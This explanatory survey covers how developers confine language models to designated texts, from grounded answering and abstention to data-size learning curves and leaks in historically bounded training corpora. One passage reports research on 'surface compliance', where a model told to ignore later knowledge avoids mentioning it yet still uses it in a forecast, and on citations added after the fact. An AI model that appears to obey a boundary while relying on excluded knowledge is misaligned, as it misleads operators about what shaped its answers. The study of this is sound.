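# Confining a language model to a designated set of texts, and what broad training adds

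## What it means to answer only from a set of texts

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. The best-known models answer questions on almost any subject, but some organisations want a model that answers only from a fixed body of texts, such as a school curriculum, a maintenance manual, a legal database or everything in print before a certain year. Those texts are the model's *designated texts*.

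Confining a model to a set of texts is difficult because the model usually learns fluency and reasoning from far more text than any manual or curriculum contains, and it also learns outside facts from that text. Keeping the fluency and reasoning without those facts requires some way to separate them.

### Where a model's facts come from

Training has two stages. In the first and by far the larger, *pretraining*, developers run the model over a large amount of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. This adjusts the same weights for both language and facts. For example, a model needs some grammar and some physics to continue the sentence "At sea level, water boils at" correctly. In *post-training*, developers use worked examples or rewards to turn the text predictor into an assistant that replies to questions and follows instructions.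 A *broad model* is one pretrained on large general collections, such as the web. A *bounded model* is one trained from scratch only on text inside a chosen boundary.

A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state from its weights (also called parameters) without being given a document. This knowledge is not stored as separate records like those in a database. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that there is no clean way to find one piece of information among the weights and delete it.

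Facts can also reach a model through its input. *Supplied context* is text that a user or a program places in the input along with the question. A short manual can be included whole. For a larger collection, a search program first selects the passages that seem relevant and supplies only those, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. If the search misses a passage, the model may not receive a fact that is in the designated texts.

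*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) introduced the term *closed-book question answering* for tasks in which a model receives a question but no document and must answer from parametric knowledge alone. More recent work, such as *NanoKnow* (2026), compares this with "open-book" answering, in which the model also receives a relevant passage. The model may still use its parametric knowledge alongside the passage. *Grounded answering* is stricter, because the supplied context must support every claim in the answer.

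A model that answers only from a set of texts must decline to answer, or *abstain*, when those texts do not settle the question. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets out this requirement with pairs of contexts for the same question, one that contains the key information and one that lacks it. The model should answer correctly from the first and abstain on the second. It can fail by *over-answering*, which is giving an answer when the context does not contain one, or by *over-abstention*, which is declining when the context does contain one.

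*Leakage* is the use of knowledge from outside the boundary, whether or not the model states it openly. Zhang and colleagues define it more narrowly, as the probability that a model answers correctly when the context lacks the information. This is easier to measure, but it counts lucky guesses and misses cases in which a model draws on its weights and gets the fact wrong.

### Four questions for a pump manual

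In an invented example of how these terms apply, a water pump's manual states that the maximum pressure is 6 bar and that the valve closes anticlockwise. A technician asks four questions of a model whose only designated text is this manual.

The technician first asks for the maximum pressure. The answer, 6 bar, is in the manual, so the model only has to find it.

If asked for the boiling point of water, the model should abstain because the manual contains nothing on the subject, even though the answer is true, harmless and widely known. Almost any broad model can produce it: 100 °C at normal atmospheric pressure. Language examiners ask the same restraint of people. British Council's *T/F/NG (and Y/N/NG) questions*, a lesson plan for the IELTS English test, has students judge from the one-sentence passage "The Wifi code is Dublin" whether Dublin is the capital of the Republic of Ireland. The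 correct answer is "not given", even for a student who knows that Dublin is the capital.

The technician then asks which way the valve closes. Ordinary valves close clockwise, and a broad model's training text presumably reflects that. This is a *knowledge conflict*, in which the supplied context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. The grounded answer is "anticlockwise". *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a test. A source *P* supports a statement *s* if an ordinary hearer would agree to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". According to the manual, the valve closes anticlockwise, even if the real valve closes the other way. The paper tells raters to ignore whether the source is correct, which it treats as a separate matter. If the manual contains a misprint, a perfectly grounded answer will therefore repeat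 it. The technician might be glad to hear that most valves close clockwise, but that remark would come from outside the manual.

Finally, the technician asks for the maximum pressure in kilopascals. One bar is 100 kilopascals, so the answer is 600. The manual contains neither the number 600 nor the conversion factor.

### Which inferences the texts permit

Few people would want the model to refuse the fourth question. A rule that allowed only what the manual literally states would also prevent the model from concluding that the valve *opens* clockwise. But the conversion factor comes from outside the manual, and a rule that allows it needs some basis for excluding the boiling point.

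A rule that allows knowledge of language but excludes knowledge of the world fails, because some facts belong to both. In the kilopascal question, a reader can't understand "6 bar" without knowing that a bar is a unit of pressure, and the factor of 100 is part of that unit's definition. It belongs in a dictionary as much as in a physics textbook. The same was true of the boiling point of water when it fixed the 100 mark on the centigrade scale.

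Linguists met this problem well before the current generation of models. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, were commenting on a competition in which programs had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and they tried to mark off the inferences that rest on language alone. They found three fairly well-defined kinds:

- Some follow from what words mean: if Bill murdered John, then Bill killed John.
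- Others follow from what an author takes for granted. Someone who writes that Bill acknowledges that the earth is round is also committed to its being round.
- A third kind rests on the assumption that a cooperative author tells all she knows. If Sue says she has four children, readers conclude that she has no fifth, though she could go on to mention one without contradicting herself.

The fourth kind, world knowledge, has no clear boundary. Zaenen and colleagues concluded that knowledge of shared calendars and systems of measurement, such as the kilopascals, cannot be separated from linguistic knowledge. They also thought it pointless to exclude stable common knowledge, such as the fact that Baghdad is in Iraq, although they wanted a more explicit definition of it.

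A more workable rule appears in the guidelines for NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), a later competition of the same type run by the US standards institute. A reader may combine the text with background knowledge, provided that the knowledge alone would not yield the conclusion. This rule sorts the technician's questions as most people would want. The answer "600 kilopascals" depends on the manual because general knowledge alone cannot supply the maximum pressure of this particular pump, whereas it can supply the boiling point of water.

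The rule does not limit how much knowledge a model may combine with the text. Suppose the technician asks how tall a column of water a pressure of 6 bar can support. The answer is about 61 metres, and working it out requires the density of water, the strength of gravity and a formula. The rule allows this answer because knowledge alone would not yield it, but a manufacturer might not want a model doing engineering calculations in the manual's name. Another problem arises when the text contains something everyone knows. If the manual printed the boiling point of water, a literal reading of the rule would bar the model from giving it, because knowledge alone would still supply it. Under the guidelines, nobody may confirm a statement without regard to the text. On that reading, the rule is about how a model reaches an answer, and the wording of the answer will not show whether the model followed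 it.

Whether a source supports a statement also depends on the reader. In one hard case from Rashkin and colleagues, the source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. To connect the two, a reader must add the times and know that these three films make up the trilogy, which not every reader knows. Rashkin and colleagues' formal definition refers to a "generic hearer" who agrees "with a chosen level of confidence", but real raters differ from that hearer in culture and in expertise, such as whether they can convert bar to kilopascals, which is automatic for a pump technician but beyond a ten-year-old.

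Exams for people set different rules about outside knowledge. IELTS excludes it, though a student must still know how to spell to confirm that the Wifi code contains the letter *b*. NCBE (2023), which produces the performance test for US bar candidates, is less strict. It gives candidates a fixed File and Library of materials and tells them that their legal education provides "the general background for analyzing the problem". A designer could reasonably adopt the NCBE rule for a legal assistant and the IELTS rule for a reading tutor.

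Sometimes the rule has to cover methods as well as facts. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) discuss models that play pupils, for instance so that trainee teachers can practise on them. They use *epistemic boundary* to mean a specification of the concepts, strategies, representations and resources that the simulated pupil can legitimately use at a given moment. A model playing a ten-year-old crosses such a boundary if it solves a sum by algebra, even if it states no outside facts. Yuan and colleagues want every such system to come with an explicit statement of its boundary. The same requirement makes sense for the pump manual. Until someone decides whether conversions, arithmetic and elementary physics are allowed, two people can read the same answer and disagree about whether it contains a leak.

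### Three different aims

People who ask for a model that "only knows the manual" may want any of three things, and a system can provide one without the others.

The first aim is that the model never learned the outside facts. This is a claim about its training, so supporting it means examining the training text. For a model that already exists, the standard of comparison is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted material. *Position* (2026), a paper on the loose use of the term "machine unlearning", insists on this standard. If *D* is the whole training collection and *F* the part to remove, the reference is a model trained on *D* without *F*. Even that model may produce some of what *F* contained, because the same information may survive elsewhere in *D* and because, as Bogen and colleagues stress, models generalise beyond the texts they learned from. A model trained on no text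 about valves might still infer "clockwise" from descriptions of screws and jar lids.

The second aim is to keep the model from stating the outside facts, which can be done by filtering its output or training it to refuse certain questions. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression and say that it and removal are "fundamentally different goals". Suppression leaves the knowledge in the weights, but for some purposes that hardly matters. For example, a publisher that wants a children's tutor to keep to the syllabus may care only about what appears on the screen.

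The third aim is that the model's answers do not depend on the outside facts, which a model can use without mentioning. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked about the 2024 US presidential election and told to use only knowledge available before January 2023. The model may avoid all mention of later events and still give a probability that reflects how the election turned out. The paper calls this outward obedience "surface compliance" and distinguishes it from the knowledge that remains and continues to shape the forecast.

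A citation does not establish independence either. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital, answers "Berlin", and cites a supplied document that says the same. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced it from its weights and then looked for a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases. They count a citation as faithful only if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. With the pump manual, the third condition means that if the manual had given 7 bar, the model would have answered 7.

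Conversely, a model can know or state an outside fact without its answer depending on that fact. A broad model can have learned the usual direction of valves and still answer "anticlockwise" because the manual gives that direction. It can also take 6 bar from the manual and add an unprompted remark about typical pumps. But complete independence from outside knowledge is too much to ask. In the kilopascal question, the answer 600 depends on the manual for the 6 and on outside knowledge for the conversion factor of 100. An operator can sensibly require that answers depend on outside knowledge only where the rule of inference allows it.

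### Five ways of setting the boundary

Restricted training limits the pretraining text to the designated texts, as *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) does with material for American elementary schools. Added training continues to train a broad model on the designated texts, so that they influence its answers more, though the model keeps its earlier knowledge. With instruction, the operator leaves the weights unchanged and tells a broad model in the input to disregard anything outside a boundary, such as everything after a certain date. With supplied documents, the operator gives the model the designated texts, or passages from them, along with each question and asks it to base its answer on them. An external store keeps facts in a collection that the operator can inspect and change, instead of in the weights, and leaves the model mainly to process language. *Knowledgeless Language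 Models* (2026) comes close to this by training on anonymised text, so that the model learns few facts and has to rely on the evidence in its input.

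## How much text a model needs to learn language, and what more text adds

Restricted training can work only if the designated texts are long enough to teach a model the language as well as the facts. Models learn most grammar from 10 to 100 million words, but common sense and reading comprehension take far more.

### Learning curves for different abilities

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some versions learned from 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books, and one learned from about 30 billion words. RoBERTa is long out of date, but newer small models learn in the same order.

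Zhang and colleagues tested what grammar a model had learned by freezing its weights and training a small classifier on its activations to identify features such as a word's part of speech or the noun a pronoun refers to. Because a classifier can learn some of this without help from the model, they also tested it on models with random weights and measured how much better it did on the trained model.

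They also used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which a single edit makes one sentence ungrammatical. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Finally, they trained each model a little further on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark that includes yes/no questions about a passage.

The models learned most grammar from relatively little text. The classifiers reached 90% of their possible improvement with fewer than 20 million words of pretraining, and about 10 million were enough for syntax alone. On BLiMP, models trained on 100 million words came within 9 points of human accuracy, and 300 times as much text added only 6 points. Almost all the improvement in subject-verb agreement came between 1 and 10 million words, while constructions that link distant parts of a sentence took up to 100 million. Even the largest model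 never properly learned to tell acceptable sentences like "Nobody ate more than two cookies" from unacceptable ones like "Nobody ate at least two cookies".

On most of the SuperGLUE tasks, scores rose fastest after 1 billion words and were still rising at 30 billion. Scores on a small and noisy test of common sense improved only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. For the published version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues added LAMA, a test with more than 50,000 fill-in-the-blank statements about facts such as where a person was born. Most of the LAMA learning curves rose fastest after 100 million words, and many showed no clear sign of levelling off at 30 billion.

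A model confined to a pump manual does not need to know people's birthplaces, and its operator may even prefer that it not know them. The model must understand language well to make good use of the manual. Common sense is harder to classify because it is outside knowledge that the model needs for reading. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models need so much text to learn common sense because people learn it mainly from experience other than language.

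The estimate that comprehension takes billions of words is less certain than the estimates for grammar. The largest model had also read news and web pages, so its training text differed from the smaller models' in subject matter as well as amount. The smaller models also stopped training once they no longer improved on held-out text. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which Raffel and colleagues trained a different type of model for a fixed number of steps. Training on about 500 million words, repeated dozens of times, gave similar results on comprehension tasks to training on 34 billion. A model may therefore need hundreds of millions of different words for comprehension rather than billions, which is still far more than any manual contains.

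### What BabyLM models learn from 10 or 100 million words

Newer evidence comes from BabyLM, an annual competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child hears. According to its organisers, the 2022 model Chinchilla was trained on more than 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) keep two standard tracks, one limited to 10 million words of training text and the other to 100 million.

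Meyer (2026), in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, entered both tracks, so the results show what ten times as much text adds. Most language models split words into fragments by a rule fixed before training, but Meyer's SubSegDeBERTa learns how to split them as it trains. The table compares its percentage scores with those of the organisers' baseline, which uses the older GPT-2 design.

| Test | Chance | GPT-2, 10M words | GPT-2, 100M words | SubSegDeBERTa, 10M words | SubSegDeBERTa, 100M words |
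|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 50 | 65.2 | 74.7 | 64.7 | 78.2 |
| EWoK (basic world knowledge) | 50 | 50.6 | 54.4 | 51.0 | 55.4 |
| COMPS (properties of concepts) | 50 | 51.8 | 55.9 | 51.3 | 57.8 |
| Entity tracking (what is in which box) | 20 | 19.1 | 16.9 | 17.9 | 22.3 |
| GlobalPIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 37.5 | 35.1 | 36.6 | 33.7 | 40.0 |

Grammar improves by 10 to 14 points, while everything else stays within 8 points of chance. But the EWoK row doesn't show much about what a small model is missing, because an older broad model also does badly on that test. *Pretraining Language Models with LoRA and Artificial Languages* (Kumar, Lango and Dušek, 2025) reports that BERT-base, a broad model from 2018, scores 84.2 on BLiMP but only 55.8 on EWoK, which is about the same as the EWoK score of SubSegDeBERTa with 100 million words.

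*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes their entry, which led the 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026. An AI research system called Qiushi Engine carried out the work, from the experiments to the final design. Its model scored 42.25 overall, against 41.80 for the best entry from another team. The overall score averages nine tests, two of which measure resemblance to human readers and learners. The model scored 68.3 on BLiMP and 49.8 on EWoK, so first place did not require any measurable world knowledge. In the 100-million-word track, the best BLiMP score on 6 May was 80.75, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

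*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' report on the previous year's competition, found that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, but worse on language-understanding tasks. Another paper at the same workshop found that such models are much worse than children at recognising when a speaker breaks the conventions of cooperative conversation, one of which underlies the inference about Sue's four children.

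Charpentier and colleagues also considered giving the models their tasks in the input, without further training, and concluded that models trained on so little text do not robustly learn from their input. They cite research that ties this ability to induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier pattern in the input and continue it. These develop only after a model has processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read. If so, a model trained only on a short manual could have trouble even when the operator includes the manual in its input.

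### Repeating and rewording scarce text

A developer with too little text can train on it several times. In the 2024 BabyLM competition, scores rose with more passes over the text. Charpentier and colleagues explain that the organisers then capped training at ten passes, both to stop teams with more computing power from gaining an advantage and because they considered dozens or hundreds of repetitions implausible as a model of childhood. The competition therefore cannot show where the benefit of repetition ends.

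One run by Yang and colleagues suggests that it can fade within that limit. After about eight passes over 10 million words, another 4 million words of ordinary training lowered the average of seven scores from 43.96 to 43.77. Raffel and colleagues' models, by contrast, still did well after dozens of passes over 500 million words. The models and tests differ too much for either result to give a general rule. Repeating a text also can't teach a model facts that the text doesn't contain or imply.

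Repetition also affects how a model uses its input. Yang and colleagues hid words in a reworded passage and measured how much better a model predicted them when the original passage came first than when neutral text did. They counted only hidden tokens that did not occur in the original. Adding exact copies of passages to the training text reduced this benefit by 0.81 nats, a unit of prediction error, while adding rewordings increased it by 0.80. A change of 0.8 nats multiplies or divides the typical probability of the right token by about 2.2.

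Both effects shrank when the two versions of a passage were too far apart in training for the model to see them together. Exact copies presumably teach the model to copy, which doesn't help when the answer needs a different word. If training is limited, rewordings seem more useful than exact copies for a model that has to explain a manual in its own words.

But Yang and colleagues used a broad model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write the rewordings. Pairs of originals and rewordings make up about 2.1 million of their 10 million words. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, used another Qwen model to shorten English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Their entry ranked first in BabyLM's multilingual track when they submitted it.

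Most of their gain came from joining neighbouring snippets into longer passages, which did not depend on the broad model and raised the average score from 39.5 to 45.8. Using the broad model to shorten and translate the passages raised it to 48.5. The broad model also made mistakes, such as attributing one speaker's closing remark to the other in a shortened conversation. That hardly matters for teaching grammar, but a similar mistake in a legal code could assign a duty to the wrong party.

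A broad model wrote all of TinyStories, a training collection that Eldan and Li created in 2023 in the style of stories for three- and four-year-olds. Edman and Fraser recount that small models trained on it could write fluently within a limited vocabulary. This is good evidence that a model needs less capacity when its text covers less, but not that a small vocabulary can teach fluency without help from a broad model. For example, a story in which a child cries because her cup broke uses simple words, but its plot draws on what the broad model learned about cups and children from text outside the collection.

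### A curriculum, a legal code and a library

A rough estimate of where typical designated texts fall on the learning curves starts with the ratio of tokens to words. One baseline in Charpentier and colleagues made ten passes over 100 million words in 12,330 training steps of 131,072 tokens each, or about 1.6 billion tokens in total. That is about 1.6 tokens per word, though the ratio varies with how a model splits words.

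The sizes below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not counts of real collections.

| Designated texts | Assumed size | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| School curriculum | 8 textbooks a year for 12 years, 100,000 words each | 9.6 million | 15 million |
| Legal code | 50 volumes of 1,000 pages, 500 words a page | 25 million | 40 million |
| Large library | 1 million different books, 100,000 words each | 100 billion | 160 billion |

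The curriculum is about as long as the smaller BabyLM collection. A model trained on it would probably learn most basic syntax, score in the 60s or low 70s on BLiMP, and do little better than chance on tests of world knowledge. The legal code is slightly longer than the 20 million words by which Zhang and colleagues found that 90% of the improvement in grammatical features had occurred. A model would need more text than that to reach the point where recall of facts improves fastest. Even this estimate for the legal code may be optimistic, because their results come from training on encyclopedia articles and books, and a code contains few questions and almost no conversation.

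Ten passes would bring the curriculum to about 150 million tokens and the code to 400 million, both well below the 2.5 billion at which induction heads begin to develop. Reaching 2.5 billion would take about 160 passes over the curriculum or 60 over the code, and repeated text probably doesn't count as much as new text.

The library exceeds that figure on the first pass and is more than three times as large as RoBERTa's full training collection. The exact sizes don't matter much, because the curriculum and the code would both still be under 100 million words if they were three times as long, and a library a third as large would still exceed 30 billion. The pump manual, at perhaps 20,000 words, is a fiftieth of the smallest amount that Zhang and colleagues tested.

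### Limits on quantity and limits on subject matter

BabyLM limits the amount of training text but not the subjects it covers, as Li and colleagues point out in describing LittleLearner. Simple English Wikipedia supplies 15 million of the 100 million words in BabyLM's collection. That collection may well include the fact that water boils at 100 °C, and BabyLM has no rule to exclude it. A small training collection makes a model's outside knowledge patchy, but a developer who wants a particular fact to be absent has to check for it.

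LittleLearner has the opposite kind of limit. Its boundary describes a type of text that is plentiful on the web, so its developers could filter web pages down to elementary-school material and still have 88 billion tokens. That is more than 5,000 times the length of the invented curriculum above, and enough to train a model that can answer open-ended questions.

When the boundary is a list of documents, a developer can't add more text without going outside it. The developer of an assistant for one pump could add other manuals to show the model how manuals are written, but the model would also learn the pressure limits of other pumps. A cutoff date is easier to work with, because everything printed before a given year may be a large amount of text. When the boundary is a single manual, a curriculum's own textbooks or a legal code, the model has to learn most of its language from text outside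 the boundary.

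## Training a model on the designated texts alone

A model that has never read an outside fact does not have to suppress it, which Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, gives as a reason to train a model on text from a past period instead of asking a modern model to imitate the period. This reasoning holds only if the training text stays inside the boundary. Anyone can check a pump manual by reading it, but teaching a model a language takes billions of words, so developers who set a boundary such as a school level or a cutoff date have to sort the text with programs. They then have to transcribe any text that comes from print, split the text into tokens and teach the finished model to answer questions. Outside knowledge can enter at each of these steps.

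### Filtering the web for elementary-school text

LittleLearner's training collection is called LittleCurriculum. Li and colleagues made it from FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational web pages, by trying to keep only material that belongs to US kindergarten through Grade 5, or roughly ages 5 to 11. They filtered the pages in five steps:

1. They began with published ratings of the age at which people learn each of about 30,000 English words. The ratings miss about 10% of the words in FineWeb-Edu, so Li and colleagues estimated the missing ages from how rare each word is. They dropped a document if more than 5% of its words had an age above 12.
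2. Google's Gemini 3 Flash sorted a sample of texts into elementary school, middle school, high school and beyond. Several prompts voted on each text, and ties went to the higher level, because letting high-school text in does more harm than leaving elementary text out. Labelling the whole of FineWeb-Edu this way would have cost about $46 million.
3. Li and colleagues therefore trained two cheaper classifiers on Gemini's labels. A fast one screened the documents that had passed the first step. A stronger one, about 50 times as expensive to run, then checked the 266 million documents on which the fast classifier and the word ages agreed.
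4. A set of rules removed any document with notation such as exponents, roots, integrals or *f(x)*. This took out only about 0.1% of what was left.
5. About 100 billion tokens remained, which was more than the training run needed. Li and colleagues used the surplus to tighten the boundary by leaving out documents that contained typically advanced words.

For the last step, they gave each word *w* a score:

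score(*w*) = log₂ (rate of *w* in out-of-scope text ÷ rate of *w* in elementary text)

A word's rate is its share of all tokens. A word with a score of 3 is eight times as common in out-of-scope text. The highest-scoring words went on a blocklist, and filtering with it removed some documents, including an announcement of Darwin Day events. The resulting corpus, LittleCurriculum, has 88 billion tokens.

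Most of these steps measure a text's difficulty rather than its subject. The stronger classifier dropped a newspaper column about children who push Lego bricks up their noses, presumably because it was written for parents. Conversely, the sentence "It was minus five degrees last night" uses only easy words but contains a negative number, a concept Li and colleagues place above Grade 5.

Li and colleagues tested the filters on two sets of texts with known grade levels. The first, CommonCoreText, has 460 passages from textbooks and recommended reading. The filters kept none of its out-of-scope passages and about 35% of the elementary ones. The elementary passages they removed were longer, with a median of 205 words against 115 for those they kept, and had longer sentences, averaging 21.7 words against 13.3. The researchers accepted this loss to get a sharp boundary. But they had used CommonCoreText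 to choose the word measure for the first step, so it isn't a fully independent test.

WeeBit, the second set, comes from a newspaper for schoolchildren and from the BBC's revision pages. Li and colleagues ran the filters on it unadjusted. Of its 6,000 passages for Grades 6 to 10, the filters kept 2.48%, or about 149. Li and colleagues read these and found that about half were debris from web pages and about a quarter were simple stories. Only three clearly contained out-of-scope concepts: fractions, the exterior angles of polygons, and negative temperatures. The fractions are debatable, since Li and colleagues count adding fractions as elementary-school mathematics elsewhere in the paper.

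### What the error rate means for the finished collection

The make-up of the finished collection depends on both the 2.48% error rate and how much of the source was in scope. If most of the source is out of scope, even a low error rate can let through a lot of out-of-scope text.

Li and colleagues report that the filters kept 35% to 42% of elementary passages across the two tests. The 35% is for CommonCoreText, so the 42% is presumably for WeeBit.

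| Type of document | In the source | Rate kept | Number kept | Share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 10,000 | 42% | 4,200 | 65% |
| Out of scope by grade label | 90,000 | 2.48% | 2,232 | 35% |
| Of these, with an out-of-scope concept | – | 0.05% of the 90,000 | 45 | 0.7% |

About a third of the result is out of scope when judged by grade label, but only a little under 1% is when judged by content. The figures differ because some texts labeled above Grade 5, such as a simple story from a Grade 7 reader, teach a model nothing above that level. Which figure matters depends on the purpose. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether LittleLearner could have learned algebra from its training text needs the content figure.

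The second figure rests on only three passages, so chance could have made it about three times too low. It may also be too high, because WeeBit's out-of-scope passages were written for schoolchildren just above the boundary and are harder to separate from elementary text than most of the web is. For example, the first step removed a cardiologist's blog without help from the classifiers. Both figures also assume that 10% of the source is in scope. If half were, the out-of-scope share would fall to about 6% by label and 0.1% by content.

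If all documents were equally long, 0.7% of LittleCurriculum would be about 600 million tokens, or 40 times the length of the invented school curriculum in the previous section. Most of that text would be ordinary sentences around the advanced concept, but the concept could still appear many times in the training data.

Li and colleagues also searched the collection itself for 126 technical phrases from the standards for Grade 6 and above, such as "kinetic energy" and "Pythagorean theorem", and found at least one in 0.09% of passages. This search requires no assumption about the source, but it finds a concept only where its textbook name appears, so it would miss a passage about a freezing night.

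### Wrong dates in library catalogues

With a cutoff date, a program can compare each document's date with the cutoff, so nobody has to judge whether a text is too advanced. But the dates come from library catalogues, which librarians did not design for this purpose.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion parameters, on English text from 1700 to 1913. Their collection, TypewriterCorpus, has 54 billion tokens. Nearly 98% of it comes from digitised books in Harvard's library, and the rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses, publishers' details and editors' credits, which can add modern text to an old book. Such text had already affected an earlier model trained on London texts of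 1800–1875, which still produces the words "Digitized by Google".

Their filter let in a different kind of modern text. The catalogue's main date is the year of printing for an ordinary book, but for a journal or an annual report it may be the year the series began. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, so a volume from two centuries later could pass as an 18th-century text.

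*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes two more ways that later text can get into the training set. Some modern documents have the wrong date, and some old works have an introduction or footnotes added by a later editor. Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. To catch later text, they built a classifier that uses the short sequences of words in each document. Talkie's answers show that the classifier missed some documents.

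The table lists facts that the two models should not have known, with the probable source of each.

| Fact from after the cutoff | Model and cutoff | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 | TypewriterLM, 1913 | A later volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series begun in 1882 |
| The Civil Rights Act of 1964 abolished segregation | TypewriterLM (first version), 1913 | A later volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives* |
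| The International Labour Organization was founded in 1919 | TypewriterLM (tuned version), 1913 | Not traced |
| Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and signed New Deal laws | talkie, 1930 | Unidentified documents that passed the classifier |
| The United Nations exists, and Germany was divided after the war | talkie (13 billion parameters), 1930 | Unidentified documents that passed the classifier |

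Levine and colleagues attribute the Roosevelt answer to an earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie in their main text, but to the 13-billion-parameter version in the caption. This discrepancy has little bearing on the leak, because they report in the main text that information about the Second World War and its aftermath leaked into the larger model too.

The details of these answers are often wrong. TypewriterLM dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 27 November 1918, although the volume that Luo and colleagues found gives 18 October and the correct date is 28 October. It also attributed the creation of the International Labour Organization to a conference in Washington, but the Paris Peace Conference created the organisation, and Washington only hosted its first annual meeting. Talkie named three real New Deal laws but dated two of them to 1935 instead of 1933. A test that accepts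 only fully correct answers would miss some of this knowledge. Luo and colleagues used a strict test that required the right year and correct further details, and the TypewriterLM version tuned on the most examples passed it for only 0.1% of later events.

### Searching old text for anachronisms

If the dates are unreliable, a developer can also search the text for mentions of things that did not yet exist at the time. Kocur searched about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 this way, and published the most detailed account of how such a search goes wrong.

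Many words that look modern also appear in older texts. The Polish word for "telephone" appears in 72,719 of the documents. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, and agitators of 1905–07 were already calling for a "Polish people's republic". Years mentioned in a text are also unreliable evidence of when it was written. A loan issued in 1908 ran until 1968, a comic story from 1905 was set in 1953, and a scanning program misread the year 1289 in an encyclopedia as 1989.

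Kocur therefore sorted the evidence by strength. Words such as "Hitler" and "Gestapo", or a modern copyright notice, were enough to exclude a document. Weaker signs, such as "computer" or a late year, counted only if the spelling supported them. Polish spelling rules of 1918 made *-cja* the standard ending for words that many earlier printers had spelled with *-cya*. The newer form made up at least 88% of such words in the confirmed leaks, but also in a good deal of genuine period print, so Kocur could not exclude a document on spelling alone.

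The search, duplicate removal and some manual checks together excluded 3,733 documents, or about 2.5% of the text. The number of documents containing "Hitler" fell from 331 to zero, but this is little evidence that no modern text remains, because the search used that word to choose what to remove. The search would miss a modern book that avoids modern words and recent dates.

Kocur looked for such books by checking the sources of 3,978 documents from outside the Polish digital libraries. Thirteen were scans from a lending collection that holds modern editions still in copyright, and the catalogue's date field had not flagged any of them.

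Translations also brought later text into the training data, because one of the sources, a library of transcribed literature, files each work under the period of the original. After training, Kocur found 79 translations still in copyright and 11 volumes of Proust that a Polish translator had produced in the late 1930s, which together make up 0.04% of the training text. Counting every work whose author or translator lived beyond 1918 gives an upper limit of 0.38% for this source. A modern translation of an old novel probably adds modern language but few modern facts.

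Text first published on the web is easier to date. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a series of models for finance, with one cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024. They used text from FineWeb, a general collection built from 96 snapshots of the web. A page captured in 2013 can't describe what happened in 2014, whatever date its author put on it, but a printed book may contain text written later than the date in its catalogue entry.

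### Modern facts from transcription software

Anything printed before the digital era has to be transcribed, and the quality of the transcription affects how much a model learns. Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. A model trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

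Cleaning cannot fix every passage. Of the 20 passages in Kocur's sample, 11 needed only light correction, with errors in 0.68% of characters. The other nine could not be repaired without the page images, because the software had mixed lines from neighbouring columns or cut sentences off in the middle.

Newer transcription programs use models that handle both images and language, and they make fewer mistakes. But Levine and colleagues found that these programs tend to insert modern facts into old text. They presumably fill in unclear words with what their training makes likely, so the transcript of a smudged page from 1920 can contain a detail that the page's author could not have known. These insertions are hard to find afterwards because the document is old and its date is correct.

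A developer therefore has to choose between damaged text from the designated set and cleaner text that contains some outside knowledge. Levine and colleagues are trying to avoid this choice by building their own transcription system for period documents.

The same risk would apply to an old pump maintenance manual that exists only on paper. If the scan of a pressure limit is unclear, a modern program might fill in the limit typical of such pumps. That number would then be in the training text, and nobody would recognise it as an outside fact without checking the original page.

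### A vocabulary from inside the boundary

Before training, the developer needs a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build one by giving each frequent sequence of letters its own token. A tokenizer built from today's web would probably have a single token for "internet", while one built from Victorian books would have to split the word into several tokens.

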